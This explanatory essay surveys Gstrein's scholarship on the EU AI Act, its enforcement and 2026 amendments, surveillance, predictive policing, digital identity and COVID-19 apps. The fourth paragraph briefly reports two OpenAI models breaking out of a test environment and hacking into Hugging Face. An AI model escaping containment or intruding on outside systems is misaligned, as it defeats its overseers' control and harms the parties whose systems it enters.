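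In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Hiring was slow, and in early 2026 the office had just over 125 staff and lacked both a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, has since put the total above 140, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the lead scientific adviser.

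The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would still leave them well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, a figure from Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

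The office has begun to use its powers. Providers' duties applied from August 2025, but Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

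The EU had already been embarrassed in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reports his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 高 also reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact for the Act would be, although the deadline was August 2025. National enforcement, which Gstrein and colleagues expected to be uneven, has so far gone worse than enforcement in Brussels.

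Their second doubt concerns democratic legitimacy, because officials rather than elected politicians will decide what many of the rules mean. They compare this with the end of the traditional light bulb. Legislators had set only broad guidelines in a directive on product design, and the Commission then phased the bulbs out between 2009 and 2013. There was a considerable backlash when people realised that "the Commission" had taken away a familiar product. Few voters will ever read an AI model's documentation, though, so public indifference may be a likelier problem with AI than a backlash.

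Gstrein and colleagues note as a safeguard that the Commission's power to amend technical parts of the Act lasts five years and that Parliament or the member states can revoke it. But the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object, so the time limit is a weaker check than it seems.

The code of practice for general-purpose models raises the same concern. It explains how providers can meet their duties, and they may rely on it once the Commission has judged it adequate. The original Act allowed the Commission to approve such a code through an implementing act, on which a committee of member-state representatives votes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this option because the code has limited legal effect. The Commission now takes into account the opinion of the board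 of member states and publishes its own assessment. The new procedure is simpler, but it gives governments less say over a document that shapes how companies apply the law.

Gstrein and colleagues thought future-proofing was probably the biggest uncertainty. The Act exempts military and national security uses, and an army can use a general-purpose model as easily as a school can. They feared that developers would move military work into separate processes that the Commission's guidance would not cover. The 2026 amendments did not change this exemption.

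The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, may also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the threshold will miss some of them unless the Commission lowers it or designates the models individually. Keeping the Act up to date therefore depends on the same delegation to officials that Gstrein and colleagues found troubling for democracy.

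### "A Story without a Plot?"

Gstrein returned to the Act in early 2026, while Parliament and the member states were considering the Digital Omnibus on AI. In his essay *The EU AI Act: A Story without a Plot?* (Gstrein, 2026), he is more forgiving of the original law than he was in 2022. He calls the mixture of product safety and fundamental rights an acceptable, pragmatic choice, since the EU regulates markets well. This approach also treated AI as one technology among others rather than as something exceptional.

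Gstrein objected mainly to how the Commission went about changing the Act. Politicians called for less regulation in general, while officials collected specific complaints about it in workshops with interested parties. This led to very technical changes to a law that did not yet fully apply, and he wrote that even specialists found them hard to interpret. Nobody explained what the amended Act was supposed to achieve, or for whom. He thought this would leave companies that "move fast and break things", along with China and the United States, to set the direction. He argued that Parliament and the member states now had to restore a political purpose based on democratic and constitutional principles.

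Gstrein accepts that companies save money at once when the EU cuts purely administrative work. But he denies that removing safeguards on how companies design AI leads directly to innovation, because he thinks Europe mainly lacks investment and infrastructure. The European Court of Auditors, cited in the 2024 article, found that European investment in AI had not kept pace with that of global competitors. This gives his view some support, since it is good evidence that regulation is not Europe's only problem, but it doesn't show that the cost of regulation is small.

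### The case for simplification and delay

Makers of high-risk systems were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but the standards explaining how to do so were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities or testing arrangements. A company that wanted to obey the law would have had to guess what it required, pay engineers and lawyers to act on that guess, and perhaps start again when the standards appeared. The public would have gained little, because in many countries nobody was ready to check the results. Large companies can afford such mistakes more easily than small ones, so keeping the date might have strengthened the companies that already dominate the market. According to the recitals of the new regulation, which set out its reasons, keeping the original date was not justified given the likely rise in costs.

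There was also a good argument for changing the AI Act's content. Machinery manufacturers faced overlapping requirements from the Act and existing safety law. Growing companies lost the concessions for small businesses once they passed the size limit, even though they still had many of the same difficulties. Industry wanted to go further. Gstrein cites European chief executives, who appealed in July 2025 for the Act to be halted, and the trade association Digital Europe, which argued in February 2026 that delay was not enough.

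Gstrein himself lists late standards and overburdened authorities among the reasons the Act's original ambition failed, so he accepts many of the facts behind the case for a delay. His criticism is stronger against the other amendments. France wanted to separate the delay from those amendments, though in the hope of a deeper reform.

Even if the delay is well justified, people who apply for jobs, credit or asylum have to wait another 16 months for the protection that the high-risk rules are meant to provide. The rules also do not cover a system that was on the market before they apply unless its design changes significantly, so the delay increases the number of older systems that may never have to comply.

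### What the EU adopted in July 2026

The Commission had proposed a delay that depended on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), MEPs approved the amended proposal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The regulation and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) set out the current timetable.

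| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines; rules on disclosing chatbots and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
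| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

Some of the other changes cut paperwork, which Gstrein was willing to accept. For instance, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized can now use the simplified technical documentation that the Act already allowed for smaller ones. Others weaken duties, such as the one on employers to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Employers now only have to take measures to support staff's learning. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance out of the high-risk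 category, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone.

The regulation also strengthens enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases it can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. The regulation promises the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on later decisions.

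### How Gstrein's predictions turned out

Gstrein thought companies needed the Omnibus to pass within a couple of weeks so they could prepare, but wrote that this would be "a legislative miracle". He was right that it would not pass that quickly, as negotiators reached a provisional deal only on 7 May. But he was discussing the August deadline, which the EU met with six days to spare. Companies had known the likely dates since May, though they saw the official text only nine days before the old deadline.

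Gstrein's complaint about legal uncertainty was fair during the eight months between the proposal and its publication as law. The fixed dates have since removed much of that uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty depends on the standards and guidelines, which the Commission has again promised to have ready in time.

He was largely right that the amendments would be piecemeal. The regulation makes more than forty separate changes to the Act and describes them as "targeted". Parliament was also less enthusiastic than in March 2024, when it passed the original Act by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, although an election had since changed its membership.

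The new bans are the best evidence against Gstrein's pessimism. Parliament and the member states added them to the Commission's proposal, and the recitals justify them partly on the grounds of the victims' human dignity. This is close to the return to constitutional principles he had asked for. But the bans respond to harm that had already occurred, which makes them reactive in his terms.

His claim that fewer safeguards will not by themselves bring innovation remains untested. The amendments have been in force only since July, and their effect will be difficult to separate from that of the investment he considers more important.

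## Surveillance, predictive policing, digital identity and COVID-19 apps

The AI Act mostly sets conditions for products before they reach the market. Much of Gstrein's other work examines how systems that governments already use, or want to introduce quickly, affect people's rights in practice.

### Government surveillance across borders

An e-mail from one resident of Groningen to another may travel through a cable that comes ashore in Britain and end up on an American company's server in Ireland. An intelligence service can copy it wherever the service, or a company that must obey it, has access. The sender's legal protection often doesn't extend that far, because courts and supervisors usually have power only within their own territory and many states protect foreigners less well than their own citizens. The sender will also rarely find out about the copying.

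In *Mapping power and jurisdiction on the internet*, Gstrein (2020) considers which international rules could narrow this gap. He suspects that Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, unintentionally encouraged states to divide up the internet when he revealed the scale of such surveillance in 2013. Russia, for example, required companies to keep its citizens' data on servers in Russia. Western governments looked for ways around mutual legal assistance, the slow procedure in which one state asks another's authorities for evidence. When Microsoft resisted an American demand for data stored in Ireland, Congress changed the law through the CLOUD Act of 2018 before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The act also lets the United States make agreements with countries such as the UK for faster access to data.

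Gstrein examines two proposals for worldwide rules. One is the "Digital Geneva Convention" that Brad Smith of Microsoft suggested in 2017, under which states would not attack technology companies or critical infrastructure and would report security flaws instead of stockpiling them. The proposal does not define surveillance or deal with access to data across borders. Gstrein also doubts Microsoft's promise of neutrality because the company supported the CLOUD Act.

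The other proposal is a draft treaty that Joseph Cannataci, the first UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, presented in March 2018. It came partly out of MAPPING, an EU-funded project in which Gstrein did much of the research for his article. The draft covers any monitoring of people by or for a state, including the collection of metadata, such as who called whom and when. It exempts only the surveillance of military personnel. For everything else, a state would need a specific law, independent oversight and remedies. The draft also sets out a test of proportionality with three steps:

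1. Is the measure useful for its purpose?
2. Is it the least invasive one available?
3. Is the result worth what people have to give up?

Under one proposal, an international body of experts would decide on cross-border requests for data, and a "Human Rights Defender" would represent the person concerned. Gstrein finds this idea compelling but doubts that states would give up so much control over criminal investigations. Even EU members had not planned such a body among themselves. He therefore recommends "blocs of trust", treaties that start in one region and admit countries from outside it. His examples are the Council of Europe's Convention 108+ on data protection and its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

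But states may join such a bloc to get data more easily, and care much less about protecting the people concerned. Several later agreements fit that pattern. A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention helps authorities request some data directly from companies abroad. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention, which showed that a worldwide agreement was possible after all. However, the convention is mainly about fighting crime and sharing electronic evidence, and human rights organisations objected that its safeguards were weak.

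Remedies have improved in other ways. After the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rules for data transfers to the United States in 2020, President Biden created a review court in 2022 to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. The EU's General Court accepted this arrangement in September 2025, though a later president could revoke the order it depends on. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain, whose tribunal had refused to hear complaints from two people because they lived abroad. That judgment supports Gstrein's faith in the Council of Europe, but the American concession came from the EU's economic power, which he trusts much less.

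He may also worry too much about fragmentation. *Infrastructural power*, a later article in the same journal, describes six strategies governments use to control internet infrastructure and finds that public debate no longer treats every such step as an unacceptable risk. Local control can protect people from foreign surveillance, but it also makes it easier for their own government to watch them.

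### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses data on past crimes to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved. Los Angeles police first tried it in 2008, using mathematics from earthquake research. *Ethical, Legal and Social Challenges of Predictive Policing* (Gstrein, Bunnik and Zwitter, 2019) compares the systems in the Netherlands and the German state of Lower Saxony.

Lower Saxony's PreMap predicts only places. It relies on the "near-repeat" theory that a burglary raises the risk for homes nearby. After each burglary, the software calculates a score for the area within 400 metres. The score is valid for 72 hours, and officers can see it on their phones. The police first worked with IBM but then developed PreMap themselves because they did not want to share crime data with a company or follow advice they could not explain.

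The Dutch Crime Anticipation System divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres and highlights those with the highest risk of crime. It uses weather data and national statistics, among other sources. Dutch police have separate tools that estimate whether a particular person will commit a crime or a terrorist attack, or become a victim. Gstrein and colleagues call this an "ethical minefield", largely because terrorism is so rare. If 170 of 17 million residents were planning an attack, a test that correctly classified 99 percent of both planners and innocent people would identify about 168 of the planners, along with some 170,000 innocent people.

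Predictions about places can go wrong in a different way, by reproducing past patrol patterns. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and police record only what they see on patrol. If habit puts 60 percent of patrols in the first district, it will produce about 60 percent of the records. Software that distributes patrols in proportion to these records will preserve the 60–40 split indefinitely. If it instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, the other will soon disappear from the data. Gstrein and colleagues cite research on American cities where records from biased policing had entered such systems. The problem should be smaller for burglary, the crime that all the German tools address, because victims usually report it.

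The article also objects that officers may be unable to explain why they are watching a street, and that residents of a "high-risk" area may suffer from its reputation. A prediction about a person can undermine the presumption of innocence, making someone "(predicted) guilty until proven innocent". EU data protection law lets individuals ask for human review of an automated decision, but this does not help much when software singles out a neighbourhood. Gstrein and colleagues suggest giving such communities a right to review the tool and how police use it. They also support a duty of care in selecting data, tighter rules on profiling, access to the courts and limits on how long police keep forecasts.

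Defenders of predictive policing answer that police without software still have to decide where to patrol, and their hunches may be just as biased and harder to check. Gstrein and colleagues concede that human decisions can be opaque too. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Artificial intelligence and predictive policing* similarly warns against both treating AI as a panacea and ignoring its potential benefits. The University of Turku's *‘Crime before it happens’* argues from the opposite side that the focus on ethics distracts from politics, meaning who gives the orders behind the technology. This is a fair challenge to Gstrein's hope that better design can reconcile security with freedom, since a well-designed tool can still serve a bad policing policy.

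The defence also depends on the software working, which Gstrein and colleagues thought practically impossible to prove in 2019. In an Amsterdam pilot, the Dutch system predicted about 30 percent of burglaries. A study in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, found a moderate effect at best. American results also vary. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by an algorithm in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, but some of them had a stake in the company that sold the algorithm. An earlier RAND experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant effect on property crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 predictions and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

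The evidence for predictions about people is even weaker. Chicago police kept a list of residents whom an algorithm considered likely to be involved in shootings. RAND researchers found in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Chicago has since abandoned the list, and in 2020 Los Angeles stopped using its software for predicting where crimes would occur.

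Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if they rely "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Tools that combine profiling with other evidence to predict offending, and tools that predict who will become a victim, are high-risk, so the main obligations for them apply only from December 2027. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, and a map based only on burglary reports is not on the high-risk list either. The Act therefore deals mainly with predictions of individual guilt and does very little about the stigma and feedback loops that can harm a whole neighbourhood. It also gives communities no right to review the software.

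### Digital identity and the "neo-feudal" future

The World Bank estimated in 2018 that a billion people had no official proof of identity, which can keep them from getting health care, schooling or a bank account. Some technologists hoped to help them with distributed ledgers, of which blockchain is the best known. Many computers share and synchronize these records, so no single authority controls them. With a "self-sovereign" identity, people would hold their credentials in a digital wallet and decide who sees them. The legal scholar Liav Orgad imagined "cloud communities" that people could join wherever they live.

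In *Digital Identity and Distributed Ledger Technology*, Gstrein and Kochenov (2020) warn that digital identity could lead to a "neo-feudal" world. Dimitry Kochenov, a scholar of citizenship law, regards citizenship as a kind of caste, because most people get it at birth and can do little to change it. A French citizen has access to the job markets of 41 countries, while someone from the Central African Republic has far fewer opportunities abroad. A digital credential would record this inequality without reducing it, and might help border guards, banks and employers enforce it more precisely. Gstrein and Kochenov therefore argue that being identifiable is not always good for a person.

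They also doubt that technology can free people from states, because an identity is of little use unless somebody with resources recognises it. Their three examples show how hard this dependence is to avoid.

| System | How it works | Problem or promise that Gstrein and Kochenov see |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, India | The state gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans | It reached 1.2 billion people by the end of 2018, but began without a specific law to limit its purposes |
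| E-Residency, Estonia | Foreigners get a digital identity for running an Estonian company online | Banks and tax authorities still judged them by where they really lived |
| Kindpakket, the Netherlands | Families in the municipality of Zuidhorn claim child benefits through an app | It is small and practical, and families do not hand over raw personal data |

Only Kindpakket uses a distributed ledger. It also uses a "zero-knowledge proof", a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a parent can prove that the family qualifies for help without disclosing its income. Gstrein and Kochenov expected local projects like this one to predominate in the near future. They recommended asking whether an application needs a decentralised, unchangeable record, whether it justifies its cost, and whether it respects human rights.

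The strongest reply concerns people who have no papers at all. In *Identity and Privacy Governance*, a collection edited by Zwitter and Gstrein (2021), Fennie Wang and Primavera De Filippi argue that self-sovereign credentials can promote economic inclusion. A trader who can prove her repayment record may get a loan even if her passport is still weak. Gstrein and Kochenov's argument about citizenship does not rule out such gains, but it helps explain why they will be limited. They develop this point in *Blockchain and citizenship*, which describes formal legal status as a key condition for taking part.

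Events in India and Estonia have since confirmed some of these doubts. India's Supreme Court ruled in September 2018 that people did not have to use Aadhaar for bank accounts, phone contracts or school admission, but the next year Parliament allowed its voluntary use by banks and phone companies. Estonia had hoped for 10 million e-residents by 2025 and got little more than 1 percent of that number.

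A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of December 2026. Many banks and other private companies will have to accept it about a year later. Germany plans to launch its wallet in January 2027. The wallet is an app that stores official identity data and other documents, such as driving licences and diplomas. It is voluntary and free for individuals. Users can share a single fact, such as being over 18, and services that want data from the wallet must register and say what they need.

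The EU's digital identity wallet offers much of the control over personal data that self-sovereign identity promised, and no member state has to use a blockchain. But the state still vouches for the holder's identity, as Gstrein and Kochenov expected. Because the wallet depends on official identification, it doesn't help undocumented migrants. Gstrein and Kochenov were wrong, at least in Europe, to expect more from local projects than from large public ones. The wallet could also make inequality worse. One risk is that more services will demand identification once it is easy, which the EU tries to prevent by requiring many of them to accept pseudonyms.

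### Contact tracing apps

Contact tracing apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other. If a user tested positive, the app could warn recent contacts. In centralised systems, a government server did the matching. In decentralised systems, including those built on Apple and Google's software, each phone downloaded anonymous codes from infected users and checked for matches itself.

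The University of Groningen's *Apps to trace COVID-19?* (2020) summarises an article in which Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter said that COVID-19 apps could help if governments followed the data protection principles of humanitarian organisations. Aid workers already had to collect sensitive data in emergencies and knew the danger of introducing immature technology in a hurry. The university also lists a later chapter by Gstrein and Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn, *Limits and Lessons of COVID-19 Apps*, in a 2024 book on European containment policies.

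Bambauer and Ray (2020) take the opposite view. In *COVID-19 Apps Are Terrible*, they argue that American apps failed because Google and Apple designed them mainly to protect privacy, which left health authorities without information they needed. *The Paradox of Digitalisation in the Case of the COVID-19 Apps* (2025) also calls for human rights law to balance privacy better with public health. The objection is serious because people can die when a safeguard makes an app useless.

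But an app could fail for other reasons. The infected person and the contact each had to use it, their phones had to register the encounter, the infected person had to get tested and report the result, and the contact had to stay at home. If each of these six steps worked 80 percent of the time, the whole chain would work in only about 26 percent of cases (0.8^6).

Early studies disagreed about whether the apps worked. AlgorithmWatch's *Digital contact tracing apps* described the evidence as contradictory after a year, and a comparison of countries on VoxEU found no evidence that the apps had helped control the disease. The best evidence of success comes from England and Wales, where about 28 percent of the population used a decentralised app. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in its first three months, depending on the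 method. A decentralised design that protected privacy could therefore still work. A central server did not guarantee success, since France's first app, which used one, alerted only 14 contacts in its first three weeks, although few people there were infected at the time.

Fears of surveillance proved partly justified. Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, knew of no case in Europe where a government had used tracing apps for mass surveillance, though it found other interferences with rights. But in Singapore, the government admitted in January 2021 that police could use tracing data in criminal investigations. Police in Mainz, Germany, later obtained data from Luca, an app for checking in at restaurants, to find witnesses to a death.

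### Vaccination passports

Gstrein, Kochenov and Zwitter (2021), in *A Terrible Great Idea?*, were much more sceptical about vaccination passports. They wrote in March 2021, when few people could get a vaccine, and judged the idea by criteria that amount to three tests:

- **Necessity:** An emergency measure must be urgent, temporary and the least drastic one available. Tests, masks and distancing were alternatives, and a long pandemic did not clearly fit the legal idea of an emergency.
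- **Effectiveness:** Scientists did not yet know how long vaccines would work, whether they protected against new variants, or how far vaccinated people could still spread the virus.
- **Discrimination:** Some people could not have the vaccine for medical reasons, and others were still waiting for it. Restaurants and airlines would have to turn them away on the state's behalf.

Politics could make the discrimination worse. Hungary used the Russian vaccine Sputnik V, which Poland did not accept, so two people with equally good protection might have different rights at a border. Gstrein and colleagues also feared "mission creep", in which a system stays in use after its original purpose has ended, and thought paper certificates were probably safer. They concluded that vaccination passports were unlikely to help fight the pandemic.

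Gstrein and colleagues report the best counterargument, which came from a group within the German Ethics Council. The group argued that once vaccines work, restricting everybody for the sake of equality also limits freedom, and that certificates could let part of society reopen sooner. This argument became stronger as vaccines became widely available in Europe during 2021.

The EU Digital COVID Certificate, which took effect on 1 July 2021, addressed some of the criticism. It was free, was available on paper, and also recorded negative tests and recovery, so travellers did not need a vaccination. But the Commission, citing urgency, had proposed it without a data protection impact assessment. Gstrein supplied a preliminary one in *The EU Digital COVID Certificate*. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB and EDPS release joint opinion on Covid-19 Green certificates*, the EU's data protection authorities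 also noted that the Commission had published no assessment of the certificate's impact.

Member states issued more than two billion certificates, and many also required them in restaurants, gyms or workplaces. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated in 2022 that these requirements raised vaccination rates by 13 percentage points in France, almost 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany, and prevented about 6,400 deaths in the three countries by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, but they are strong evidence against the prediction that passports would do little good.

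They also support another of Gstrein and colleagues' warnings, that a widely used passport is a proxy for an obligation. Passports worked largely by pressuring people to get vaccinated, so governments could achieve much of the effect of a vaccine mandate without passing one. Many people resented the certificates for that reason.

The fear of mission creep only partly came true. The EU extended the certificate once, by a year, and let it expire on 30 June 2023. The World Health Organization then adopted the technology for a permanent global network to verify health documents, starting with COVID-19 certificates, with plans to add routine vaccination records.
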